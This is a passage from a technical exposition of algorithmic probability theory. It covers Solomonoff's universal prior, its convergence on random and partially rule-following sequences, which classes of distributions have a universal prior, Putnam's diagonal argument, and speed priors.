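The construction starts with any universal M and builds a sequence $\alpha$ bit by bit. The next bit is 0 if $M(\alpha_{<n}0)\le 2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. If M assigns the 0 more than $2^{-n}$, less than $2^{-n}$ is left for the 1, so $M(\alpha_{1:n})\le2^{-n}$ in both cases. Hence $\alpha$ is random for the fair coin, with $c=1$. If all infinite sequences are arranged from left to right in dictionary order, a program's estimate of $\alpha$ moves only to the right as its estimates of M rise.

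Let $\nu$ assign fair-coin probabilities to sequences left of $\alpha$ and zero probability to those right of it. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below because its approximations of $\alpha$ only move right. Wherever $\alpha$ continues with 01, any sequence that matches $\alpha$ up to that point but has a 1 instead of the 0 lies right of $\alpha$. So $\nu$ assigns probability 1 to that 0, although the correct probability is 1/2. The mixture $\frac89\nu+\frac19M$ is universal because it contains $M$, and it assigns each such 0 a probability of at least 2/3. These places make up a positive fraction of all steps, so the mixture's predictions do not converge to 1/2 along $\alpha$.

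The bad sequences have total probability zero, so coin flips will almost surely not produce one. Hutter and Muchnik also show that large total errors are very unlikely. They measure the error at each step by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. If $\mu$ has weight $2^{-100}$, the expected total over all steps is at most $100\ln2$, about 69. The probability that the total exceeds this bound by 20 or more is below $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000.

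Dominance alone cannot ensure convergence on every random sequence, as Hutter shows with mixtures of biased coins. Replacing M with such a mixture in the definition above defines randomness relative to the mixture. The mixture then converges on all random sequences if the biases in the class are dense, but can fail if there are gaps. For example, suppose the class has two equally weighted coins, which land on 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4. The sequence 010101… is random for both because they assign the same probability to each even-length prefix. After each of these prefixes, the mixture predicts a 1 with probability 1/2, which is wrong for either coin.

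Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some universal M converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but they found a non-universal predictor, W, that does. The semimeasure $\nu$ that caused the problem above has total probability less than 1, and W excludes semimeasures of this kind. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* gives the rule. For each length $n$, it adds up the probabilities that a semimeasure gives to all strings of that length, keeps them if the total exceeds $1-1/n$, and otherwise replaces them with zero. Measures always total 1, so they are unchanged, while a semimeasure with a total of 0.9 becomes zero on all strings of ten or more symbols.

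W is a mixture of these trimmed semimeasures, and on long strings only the measures contribute noticeably. It still dominates every estimable measure, so it also converges with probability 1, but its error bound is worse. The $i$-th member has weight $i^{-6}2^{-i}$, so the bound $\ln(1/w)$ is about 735 for the thousandth member. With weights proportional to $1/i^2$, which M can match up to a constant factor, the bound would be about 14. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish how fast W converges on an individual random sequence.

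### When only some symbols follow a rule

Suppose someone chooses the odd-numbered bits of a sequence however they like, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, as in 001100001100. People spot this pattern quickly. If coin flips determined the odd bits, the sequence would come from an estimable measure and M would learn the pattern too. If no estimable measure describes the choices, the standard proof does not apply, because it bounds the total logarithmic penalty over all symbols, and the odd bits alone can make that total infinite.

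The problem also arises in classification. A simple rule may assign the right letter to each image of a character even if the images have no simple or even computable source. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff's normalised prior, $M_{\text{norm}}$, still learns such rules. Take a computable rule that, after any string, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule predicts infinitely many bits of $\omega$ and is always right, then the probability $M_{\text{norm}}$ assigns to those bits tends to 1.

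The proof looks at programs that print the past correctly and then the wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, a machine can watch a program's output and stop it at the first violation. Each program then prints one definite string and halts. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints exactly $x$ and halts. Up to a constant factor, M gives the wrong continuation no more probability than $m$ does. Flipping the last bit of a string changes its description length by at most a constant, so $m$ gives the right and wrong continuations similar probabilities. It follows that

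$$M_{\text{norm}}(\text{wrong bit}\mid\omega_{<n})\;\le\; c\,\frac{m(\omega_{1:n})}{M(\omega_{1:n})}.$$

The numerator counts only programs that halt after printing the string, while the denominator also counts those that continue. The ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. In 2011, this last claim relied on an unpublished theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public proof of the theorem, but their method gives one.

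Normalisation matters here, though it makes no difference to most results about M. Lattimore and colleagues show that unnormalised M can fail even on repeated bits, because after some strings it assigns almost all the probability to the sequence ending. Such a string $z$ can be constructed by choosing a number $n$ and extending $z$ one bit at a time. Whenever the current estimate of $M(z0)$ or $M(z1)$ exceeds $2^{-n}$, the other bit is appended. Each extension discards more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process must stop, and then $M(z0)+M(z1)\le2^{1-n}$. But $M(z)$ is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program needs only $n$ to construct $z$. For $n=30$, ignoring constants, $M(z)$ is roughly $2^{-10}$, while $M(z0)+M(z1)$ is at most $2^{-29}$.

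Joining such strings and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which M's probability for the repeated bit stays above a positive constant but does not converge to 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov expect convergence to fail in this way for some universal semimeasures but not for all.

### How fast the errors shrink

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the sum of the errors on the fixed bits has a bound that depends on the rule's description length, as it does for a computable sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it does not. Let $e_n$ be the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the wrong bit at a fixed position $n$. For repeated bits, there is a sequence on which the sum of the $e_n$ is infinite. It grows slowly: for infinitely many $N$, the sum over the first $N$ symbols is at least a constant times $\log N/\log\log N$, which is less than 5 when $N$ is a million. On the other hand,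 if a $k$-bit program decides which strings obey the rule, then for every power $\gamma>1$

$$\sum_{n\text{ fixed}}e_n^{\gamma}\;\le\;O\bigl(k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}\bigr).$$

Errors of size $1/n$ are an example, because their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Someone who always guesses the more likely bit under M therefore makes only finitely many mistakes on the fixed bits, while someone who guesses at random with M's probabilities may make infinitely many in expectation.

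Both results come from a game between two players, Alice and Bob, based on earlier work by Mikhail Andreev and Akim Kumok. Alice puts weights $w(x)$ on finite strings, up to a total of 1. Bob assigns probabilities $B(x)$ that form a semimeasure. They take turns and may only raise their numbers. Alice wins if there is an infinite sequence along which

$$\sum_{x}\left(\frac{w(x)}{B(x)}\right)^{\gamma}>s,$$

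where $x$ runs over the beginnings of the sequence. Bob wins if he can prevent this forever.

For the upper bound, let $w(x)$ be the probability that M assigns to a violation of the rule immediately after $x$. Alice raises $w(x)$ as the estimates of M improve, and Bob responds by directing probability along sequences that obey the rule. A program that contains the rule can compute Bob's responses, so by dominance M is at least about $2^{-k}B$. The error after $x$ is then at most about $2^k\,w(x)/B(x)$, and if Bob wins, the sum of the $\gamma$-th powers of the errors is at most about $2^{\gamma k}s$. This bound is exponential in $k$ because the dominance factor multiplies every error, whereas only the logarithm of that factor appears in Solomonoff's bound.

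If Bob knew all of Alice's weights in advance, he could win with $\gamma=s=1$. He loses because he has to commit too early. Suppose that Alice starts by putting 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. Bob needs

$$\frac{1/4}{B(0)}+\frac{1/4}{B(00)}\le1.$$

Since $B(00)$ cannot exceed $B(0)$, this requires $B(0)\ge1/2$. If Bob chooses more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, and Alice wins by putting her remaining 1/2 there. If he chooses exactly 1/2, then $B(00)$ must also be 1/2. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01, where Bob can never put more than 1/2. Even if he raises $B(0)$ to 1, the sum along 01 is at least $1/4+1=5/4$.

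Alice can nest such traps inside one another to force any total $s$ on strings whose length is exponential in $s$, so the sum can grow roughly like $\log N$. Her strategy applies to M if Bob's numbers are the rising estimates of M. Alice's moves then define a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which M dominates, so M gives violations of the rule enough probability to make the sum diverge.

For $\gamma>1$, Bob can win by limiting how often each size of ratio occurs. For each $i=1,2,\dots$ he allows fewer than $C_i=i(i+1)2^i$ beginnings of any one sequence to have $w(x)/B(x)>2^{-i}$. When there are $C_i$ of them, he adds just enough probability $\delta$ along the longest to bring one ratio down to $2^{-i}$. This reduces the excess weight $w(x)-2^{-i}B(x)$ by $2^{-i}\delta$ at each of the $C_i$ strings, so by $i(i+1)\delta$ in total. Alice has only a total weight of 1, so Bob spends at most $1/(i(i+1))$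 on level $i$. These amounts add up to 1 over all levels, so he never runs out. Apart from at most three larger ratios, which he handles separately, the sum is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}C_i\left(\frac{2}{2^{i}}\right)^{\gamma}=2^\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}i(i+1)\,2^{-(\gamma-1)i}.$$

This equals 32 for $\gamma=2$ and is infinite for $\gamma=1$.

It is unknown whether a polynomial bound holds for general rules, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove one for classification. If a $k$-bit program computes the correct labels within a fixed computable time bound, the sum of the $\gamma$-th powers of the label errors is at most $O(k^{1+\gamma}\log^{2\gamma}k)$, where the constant depends on the time bound. For $k=100$ and $\gamma=2$, ignoring constants, this is about $2\times10^9$, compared with about $10^{68}$ for general rules.

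The improvement comes from letting Bob play against all classifiers shorter than $k$ bits at once. His strategy then depends on $k$ rather than on the particular classifier, which removes the factor $2^{\gamma k}$. A program can list these classifiers because the time bound lets it cut off any that run too long. Simply splitting Bob's probability among almost $2^k$ classifiers would reintroduce an exponential factor, so Bauwens and Kuznetsov group them by majority vote. At each label, the classifiers that agree with the majority stay in the group and the others leave. Those that leave are at most half of the group, so $k$ rounds of grouping suffice. This works because all classifiers predict at the same positions, which general rules need not do.

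### Treating the free symbols as inputs

The sum of errors is infinite even if every label is 0. M is a joint prior over inputs and labels, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the inputs.

Suppose that hypothesis A treats the inputs as fair coin flips and always gives label 0. Hypothesis B predicts the first ten input bits correctly and gives label 0 nine times and then 1. A starts with 1,000 times the weight of B. After the tenth input, B has gained a factor of $2^{10}=1024$ from the inputs, so a mixture that predicts both inputs and labels gives the wrong label, 1, a probability of 51%. A mixture that takes the inputs as given still has the original weights, because both hypotheses predicted the first nine labels correctly, and it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1%.

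An input-conditioned prior, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov call an online semimeasure, satisfies

$$P(x_1,b_1,\dots,b_{n-1},x_n)=P(x_1,b_1,\dots,b_{n-1}),$$

where the $x_i$ are inputs and the $b_i$ are labels. A new input leaves the probability unchanged, and only labels divide it. Among the lower semicomputable priors of this kind there is again one, $M_{\text{on}}$, that dominates all the others. Let $H_n$ be the inputs and correct labels before step $n$, and let a program of $k$ bits compute the correct labels $f(x_n)$. Then

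$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(1-M_{\text{on}}(f(x_n)\mid H_n,x_n)\bigr)&\le\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac1{M_{\text{on}}(f(x_n)\mid H_n,x_n)}\\&\le\ln\frac1{M_{\text{on}}(H_{N+1})}\\&\le k\ln2+O(1).\end{aligned}$$

As in the proof for a computable sequence, the logarithms combine into one, here because the inputs do not change the probability. With a joint prior, a factor for the probability of each input would remain. The last line follows from dominance, since the prior that runs a random program on the inputs assigns the correct labels a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. For a 100-bit classifier, the bound is about 69 plus the constant. It holds for any sequence of inputs and does not limit the classifier's running time.

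The joint prior fails in this way only on rare inputs. For the rule that every label is 0, Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the set of sequences on which it fails has probability zero under every computable measure. An agent therefore avoids these sequences with probability 1 if its policy and environment are both estimable. This guarantee does not extend to agents whose policies are not estimable.

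The input-conditioned prior requires a fixed division between inputs and predicted symbols. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that it cannot be used if the events of interest overlap or depend on the inputs. An agent's history is divided into actions, which are the inputs, and percepts, which are predicted, and AIXI's prior over environments is input-conditioned in this way.

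## Which classes of distributions have a universal prior

Any countable class of distributions has a prior that dominates all its members, because a weighted sum of the members does, but this sum may be harder to compute than the members are. Solomonoff's M is lower semicomputable and dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so it belongs to the class it dominates. A larger class is more likely to contain the true source, but if the class is too large, no program can approximate a prior that dominates it.

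Dominance requires more than giving every string a positive probability. Young's example is a machine that copies its input. When fed coin flips, it prints any given string of $n$ bits with probability $2^{-n}$. A machine that prints only zeros gives a string of $n$ zeros probability 1. For 20 zeros, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about a million, and this factor grows without limit as $n$ increases, so the copying machine's prior does not dominate the prior of the machine that prints only zeros.

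### Hutter's classification

Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, answered the question for four grades: finitely computable, estimable, lower semicomputable and limit-computable. Each grade has a class of measures and a class of semimeasures. Since every lower semicomputable measure is estimable, that makes seven different classes, and there are 49 ways to ask whether one class contains a prior that dominates all members of another. The answer is yes in 15 cases and no in 34. They reduce to a small table, because "finitely computable" always gives the same answer as "estimable":

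| Is there such a prior that dominates... | all estimable measures? | all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimable measure or semimeasure | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit-computable measure or semimeasure | Yes | Yes | No |

A prior that dominates a class also dominates every smaller class, and a prior of one grade also belongs to every higher grade. Four facts therefore settle all 49 cases:

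- A lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures.
- A limit-computable measure dominates them too.
- No estimable semimeasure dominates all finitely computable measures.
- No limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

Levin proved the first of these and Solomonoff the second. The two negative results were new, and Hutter's 2005 paper contains the proofs.

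### Two priors that dominate

The mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ over all lower semicomputable semimeasures dominates each of them and is itself lower semicomputable. At stage $t$, a program computes the current lower bounds on $w_i$ and $\nu_i(x)$ for the first $t$ semimeasures in the list and sums their products. As $t$ grows, the bounds rise and more terms join the sum, so the total never falls, and it converges to $\xi(x)$. Therefore $\xi$ appears in its own list, say as $\nu_k$. This is consistent because it only requires $\xi(x)\ge w_k\,\xi(x)$, which is always true. The same method does not work for estimable measures, because no program can list exactly the machines that compute them.

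To obtain a measure, Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities of the next bit $a$ after each string $x$ so that they sum to 1:

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(a\mid x)=\frac{\xi(xa)}{\xi(x0)+\xi(x1)}.$$

The denominator is at most $\xi(x)$, because $\xi$ is a semimeasure, so the rescaled probability is at least $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$. The probability of a whole string is the product of these factors, and the product of their lower bounds telescopes:

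$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(x_{1:n})\;\ge\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}=\frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{\xi(\epsilon)}\;\ge\;\xi(x_{1:n}).$$

Normalisation therefore never lowers the probability of a string, so $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ dominates everything that $\xi$ dominates. $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ is a product of ratios of quantities that a program can approximate from below. Such ratios are limit-computable, so $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ is too. It can't be lower semicomputable, because a lower semicomputable measure is estimable and no estimable prior dominates everything that $\xi$ dominates.

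### The diagonal argument

The proof of that last claim goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a prediction. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required that such a formula be computable and that, on every computable sequence, the probability it gives to the correct next symbol eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. He showed that no formula meets both conditions.

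Take any predictor $P$ whose probabilities a program can compute exactly, and build a sequence against it one bit at a time. After $x_{<t}$, compute the probabilities that $P$ gives to 0 and to 1, and append a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. There always is one, since the two probabilities sum to at most 1. If both qualify, append 0. Every step multiplies the probability of the string by at most 1/2, so

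$$P(x_{1:n})\le 2^{-n}.$$

Over the first 1,000 bits, $P$ has a total logarithmic loss of at least 1,000 bits, which is no better than predicting 1/2 every time. But a short program can print the whole sequence, since it only needs to contain $P$ and the loop just described. If this program is 300 bits long, $M$ has a total loss of at most 300 bits, no matter how much of the sequence it predicts.

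A learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives a 1 the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ flips with $k$ ones. Suppose each bit of a sequence is the one this learner considers less likely, with ties going to 0. Both bits start with probability 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. Both bits now have probability 1/2 again, and the pattern repeats to give 010101…. The learner loses about 1,005 bits over the first 1,000 symbols because its predictions depend only on how often each bit has occurred, so it can't pick up the alternation.

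The measure $\rho$ that gives probability 1 to the sequence built against $P$ is finitely computable. If $P$ dominated $\rho$ with a constant $w>0$, then $2^{-n}\ge w$ would hold for every $n$, which is impossible.

If $P$ is only estimable, a program can't always determine whether a probability is at most 1/2. But it can estimate both bits' probabilities to within 0.01 and append the bit with the lower estimate. That bit's true probability is below 0.51, so $P$ still loses at least 971 bits over 1,000 symbols, and the conclusion is the same.

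The argument also works for distributions over whole numbers rather than sequences. Hutter splits the numbers into the groups 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on, with $2^{n-1}$ numbers in the $n$-th group. In each group, a distribution $Q$ gives probability $1/(n(n+1))$ to the number that is least likely under $P$, and zero to the others. These probabilities add up to 1. The least likely number in a group can't have more than the average probability, so $P$ gives it at most $2^{-(n-1)}$. In the 20th group, $Q$ gives the chosen number a probability of 1/420 and $P$ gives it at most 1/524,288. The ratio is above 1,200, and it has no upper limit as $n$ grows.

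### Attempts to avoid the argument

In a 1963 essay, Putnam gave the example of a law that holds exactly at the prime-numbered positions. He argued that scientists could establish such a law with their existing methods, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that inductive logic need only consider laws of finite span, in which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This restriction removes the contradiction, because a program can list all laws of finite span with rational probabilities and compute a mixture over them, and the sequence built against this mixture lies outside the class. However, the mixture comes with no guarantee for any other kind of pattern.

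Putnam believed that the diagonal argument affected only formulas like Carnap's. In the hypothetico-deductive method, scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that fits the data. If someone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. But Sterkenburg points out that the method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a supply that includes every one of them is incomputable. A Bayesian with the same supply would also succeed by forming a mixture over it. Without the supply, both methods are subject to the diagonal argument, which applies to any computable rule for predicting the next symbol from the previous ones.

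The argument does not apply to M because M is not estimable. There is a sequence that always continues with the bit that has the lower probability under M, but no program can print it. A program would have to print each bit based on its current estimates of M, and later estimates might show that the choice was wrong.

Sterkenburg compares this with a standard fact about computable functions. Suppose a program could list all computable functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that are defined on every whole number. Then $g(i)=f_i(i)+1$ would also be computable and defined everywhere, so it should be in the list, but it differs from every function there. This contradiction disappears if the list also includes functions whose programs sometimes run forever, because $g$ can then be in the list and be undefined at its own position. Semimeasures similarly include machines that stop producing output, so a program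 can list them all.

### The argument with a halting oracle

By the fourth fact, no prior that an ordinary program can approximate is universal for all limit-computable measures. The proof repeats the diagonal argument with a halting oracle, using the fact that a function is limit-computable if and only if it is estimable with such an oracle.

One half of this equivalence came up earlier, where the oracle tested whether a sequence of estimates would still change by more than a given amount. For the other half, suppose a program estimates $f(x)$ with the oracle's help. It makes only finitely many oracle queries before it halts. An ordinary program can simulate it by answering each query with "halts" if the queried program has halted within $t$ steps and "runs forever" otherwise. Once $t$ is large enough, all of these answers are correct and remain so. The simulation's outputs therefore converge,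 which makes $f$ limit-computable.

Now let $P$ be any limit-computable semimeasure, such as $M_{\text{norm}}$. A program with a halting oracle can estimate $P$'s predictions to within 0.01 and keep appending the bit with the lower estimate. $P$'s loss is again at least 971 bits over 1,000 symbols. Since the program needs only a halting oracle, the sequence it prints is limit-computable, and so is the measure that gives this sequence probability 1, which $P$ does not dominate.

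The semimeasures that can be approximated from below with a halting oracle also have a universal member, by the same construction as before. This member dominates all limit-computable measures, so by the result just proved it isn't limit-computable, which means no ordinary program can compute it even in the limit.

Of the seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate. Hutter notes that in general there is no largest such class. Every limit-computable prior fails to dominate some limit-computable measure. Averaging the two gives another limit-computable prior, which dominates that measure as well as everything the first prior dominated. One can repeat this indefinitely, but each step adds only one measure. Schmidhuber's cumulatively enumerable measures are a more natural extension.

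### How computable M and its variants are

The classification concerns the probabilities of whole strings. To predict the next symbol, one needs conditional probabilities, and these can be harder to compute. Leike and Hutter work out the grade of both for M, for $M_{\text{norm}}$ and for the measure mixture $\overline M$, which counts only the runs that never stop printing:

$$\overline M(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{|y|=n}M(xy).$$

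Dividing $\overline M$ by the constant $\overline M(\epsilon)$ turns it into a measure, $\overline M_{\text{norm}}$. The results are:

| Prior | Probability of a string | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Lower semicomputable ($\Sigma_1$), not estimable | Limit-computable ($\Delta_2$), not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | Limit-computable ($\Delta_2$), not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ | Limit-computable ($\Delta_2$), not $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
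| $\overline M$ | $\Pi_2$, not limit-computable | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ |
| $\overline M_{\text{norm}}$ | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ | $\Delta_3$, not $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$ |

For $\overline M$ and $\overline M_{\text{norm}}$, Leike and Hutter prove the negative parts only for particular universal machines.

The conditional $M(1\mid x)$ is one level higher than $M$ because it involves a division. It exceeds a number $q$ when $M(x1)>q\,M(x)$, which means that there is some number $r$ with $M(x1)>r\ge q\,M(x)$. A search can confirm that $M(x1)>r$, since the lower bounds on $M(x1)$ will eventually pass $r$, but it can't confirm that $r\ge q\,M(x)$, because that requires the lower bounds on $q\,M(x)$ to stay at or below $r$ at every later stage. The condition therefore combines a "there is" with a "for every", which puts it on the second level.

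For an estimable measure that gives every string positive probability, conditional probabilities are no harder to compute than string probabilities, because the numerator and denominator both come with error bounds. The same is true of $M_{\text{norm}}$, whose string probabilities already contain divisions.

Sterkenburg proves that M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. If they were, a search could find a number $t_0$ such that M predicts another 1 with probability above 1/2 after $t_0$ ones. Such a number exists because M's predictions converge on the sequence 111…. We could then write $t_0$ ones followed by a 0, search for a number $t_1$ such that M again predicts a 1 with probability above 1/2 after $t_1$ more ones, write those ones and another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many zeros, and M would give each of those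 zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge on every computable sequence.

For the measure mixture, it is difficult to tell which runs print forever. Leike and Hutter take a list of $\Pi_2$ questions that no program can answer in the limit. For the $n$-th question, they write a program that prints $n+1$ ones and a 0, then keeps printing forever if and only if the answer is yes. They build a universal machine that runs this program on an input of $n+2$ bits. Apart from these special programs, the machine treats ones and zeros symmetrically. The probabilities under $\overline M$ of the string of $n+1$ ones and a 0 and the string of $n+1$ zeros and a 1 are therefore equal if the answer is no, and differ by $2^{-n-2}$ if it is yes. If $\overline M$ were limit-computable, a program could estimate this difference in the limit and so answer the question.

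These grades also matter for AIXI, which plans with conditional probabilities.

### Whether M is universal among predictors

Sterkenburg's main objection, set out in the paper on Putnam's argument and restated in 2026, rests on the difference between M's string probabilities and its predictions. One can treat the members of a class as hypotheses about the source or as rival predictors. On the second reading, M looks like the best possible predictor, because it is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and loses at most a constant number of bits more than any other.

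But a predictor has to supply conditional probabilities, and M's are only limit-computable. Anyone who accepts M as a possible method should therefore compare it with every limit-computable predictor, and some of these predict better than M. On the sequence constructed against M with the halting oracle, a limit-computable predictor with that sequence hard-coded has zero loss, while M loses almost one bit per symbol.

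Restricting the rivals to predictors whose conditional probabilities are lower semicomputable does not help either. M is not one of these predictors, and for each of them the search for runs of ones produces a computable sequence on which the predictor does not converge. With stronger oracles, both arguments extend to every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

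In their paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter require only that an ordinary program can converge to the ideal, since otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. M's predictions meet this requirement, and they converge to the true probabilities for every estimable source. The negative results also support this answer. Any predictor whose conditional probabilities are estimable or lower semicomputable fails on some computable sequence, so of the grades considered here, limit-computability is the lowest at which a predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg is right that M is not the best predictor of its own grade, but an ideal for learning from estimable sources doesn't have to be.

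However, this defence does not single out M. Sterkenburg notes that someone who wants only reliability could use a mixture over all computable measures, which is a proper measure and needs a more natural assumption about the source. Such a mixture can also be limit-computable. If the machines give their probabilities as exact fractions, one can use a halting oracle to check whether each machine will produce its next probability, follow the machine as long as it will, and switch to a fair coin if it won't. Unlike this mixture, M also dominates semimeasures, and the proofs for sequences in which only some symbols follow a rule use this property.

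### What a computable prior gives up

A prior that a program can compute has to leave out some computable sequences. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed leaving out those that take too long to compute. The speed prior is based on a procedure that, in phase $i$, runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Strings that appear in earlier phases receive more probability.

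Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that Schmidhuber's prior $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has a simple form up to a constant factor, and they propose a variant, $S_{Kt}$. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$, then

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

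The sums run over the programs that print $x$, as in the definition of M. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps contributes $2^{-10}$ to M, $2^{-20}$ to $S_{Kt}$ and about $2^{-30}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}$. Under $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can print within a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million.

Using $S_{Kt}$ instead of M loses little on sequences that are quick to compute. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols within $n^2$ steps. Then $S_{Kt}(x_{1:n})$ is at least $2^{-100}/n^2$, so the total logarithmic loss is at most $100+2\log_2 n$ bits. For a million symbols this is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for M. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so at most about 140 guesses are wrong. If the program needs $2^n$ steps instead, the bound becomes $100+n$ bits, which is worse than the $n$ bits lost by predicting 1/2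 every time. M's bound is 100 bits regardless of the program's running time.

The two speed priors have different known guarantees for random sources. For measures that a program can compute to within a constant factor in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ satisfies a bound on the excess loss like M's, but with a term of order $\log n$ in place of the constant $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. The same proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ because program length counts twice, which squares the probability of the data in the bound. For a fair coin, the bound then grows in proportion to $n$ and gives no useful guarantee. Whether $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predicts random sources well is an open question, and Filan and colleagues suspect that it has no guarantee as good as that of $S_{Kt}$.

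But $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is much easier to compute than $S_{Kt}$. After $k$ phases, the programs not yet found can add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}$. A string of $n$ bits has a probability of at least roughly $2^{-2n}$, so about $2n$ phases are enough for a good estimate. For $S_{Kt}$, very long programs together can still add about $1/k$ after $k$ phases, so a good estimate takes roughly $2^n$ phases. Each phase takes more than twice as many steps as the last, so for a string of 10 bits, ignoring constants and smaller factors, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes about 40 million steps and $S_{Kt}$ takes more than $2^{1000}$.

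Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, again by the diagonal argument. If a program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ in polynomial time, it could produce in polynomial time the sequence that always continues with the less likely bit. The theorem on quick sequences would allow only about $\log n$ wrong guesses on this sequence, but every guess would be wrong. A similar argument applies to $S_{\text{Fast}}$. However, on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes polynomial time to compute, while the known bound for $S_{Kt}$ is exponential.

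A predictor that runs in polynomial time cannot learn every polynomial-time source. Filan and colleagues describe an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk, in which the user first fixes a polynomial limit on a source's running time and a limit on how much of its program it may read. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time and learns every source within these limits. A sequence constructed to make the predictor fail can also be computed in polynomial time, but it exceeds the limits.

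## Universal priors for limit-computable sequences

A prior that an ordinary program can approximate cannot dominate every limit-computable measure, but some of these priors dominate more such measures than M does. We can construct a larger prior than M by letting the machines that define M correct what they have printed, or by giving them a halting oracle.

### Machines that revise their output

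Schmidhuber compared three types of machine in 2000 and published the theory in a journal in 2002, in *Hierarchies of generalized Kolmogorov complexities and nonenumerable universal measures*. A monotone machine can only add symbols to its output. An upward-revising machine, which Schmidhuber calls an enumerable output machine, can also replace its output, but only with a string that comes later in dictionary order. For example, it can change 0111 to 1, but not 1 to 0111. A freely revising machine, or general Turing machine, can rewrite any symbol any number of times. Its program describes a sequence if every symbol eventually stops changing.

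The output of an upward-revising machine always settles. For example, its first ten symbols can only move forward through the 2,047 strings of at most ten bits, so they change at most 2,046 times.

A machine that can freely revise its output may keep changing a symbol forever, and no such machine can determine, even in the limit, which programs settle. The proof adapts the one for the halting problem, replacing the program that runs forever with one that keeps flipping its first symbol.

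### Two sequences that no program can print

An upward-revising machine can print the halting list, whose $n$-th symbol is 1 if the $n$-th program halts and 0 otherwise, because it only ever needs to change a 0 to a 1. No monotone machine can print this list, but M still has very little loss on it, because the first $n$ symbols can be computed from the number of 1s among them.

If we know that exactly three of the first eight programs halt, we can run all eight in parallel until three have halted, and then we know that the other five never will. This is the idea behind Barzdins' lemma. A program can print the first $n$ entries of the halting sequence given only $n$ and the number of the first $n$ programs that halt. Each number takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so M's loss is at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant and a few bits to mark where the numbers end. For $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $2\log_2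 n$ is about 40 bits.

We can save about half of this by rounding the number of entries up to a power of two. The program then stores the exponent 20 and the number of halting programs among the first $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. It prints more entries than we need, but M counts every program whose output begins with the right string. The loss is now about 20 bits plus the smaller terms. If the smaller terms total 310 bits, M makes at most 330 wrong predictions in a million, since each one adds at least one bit to the loss.

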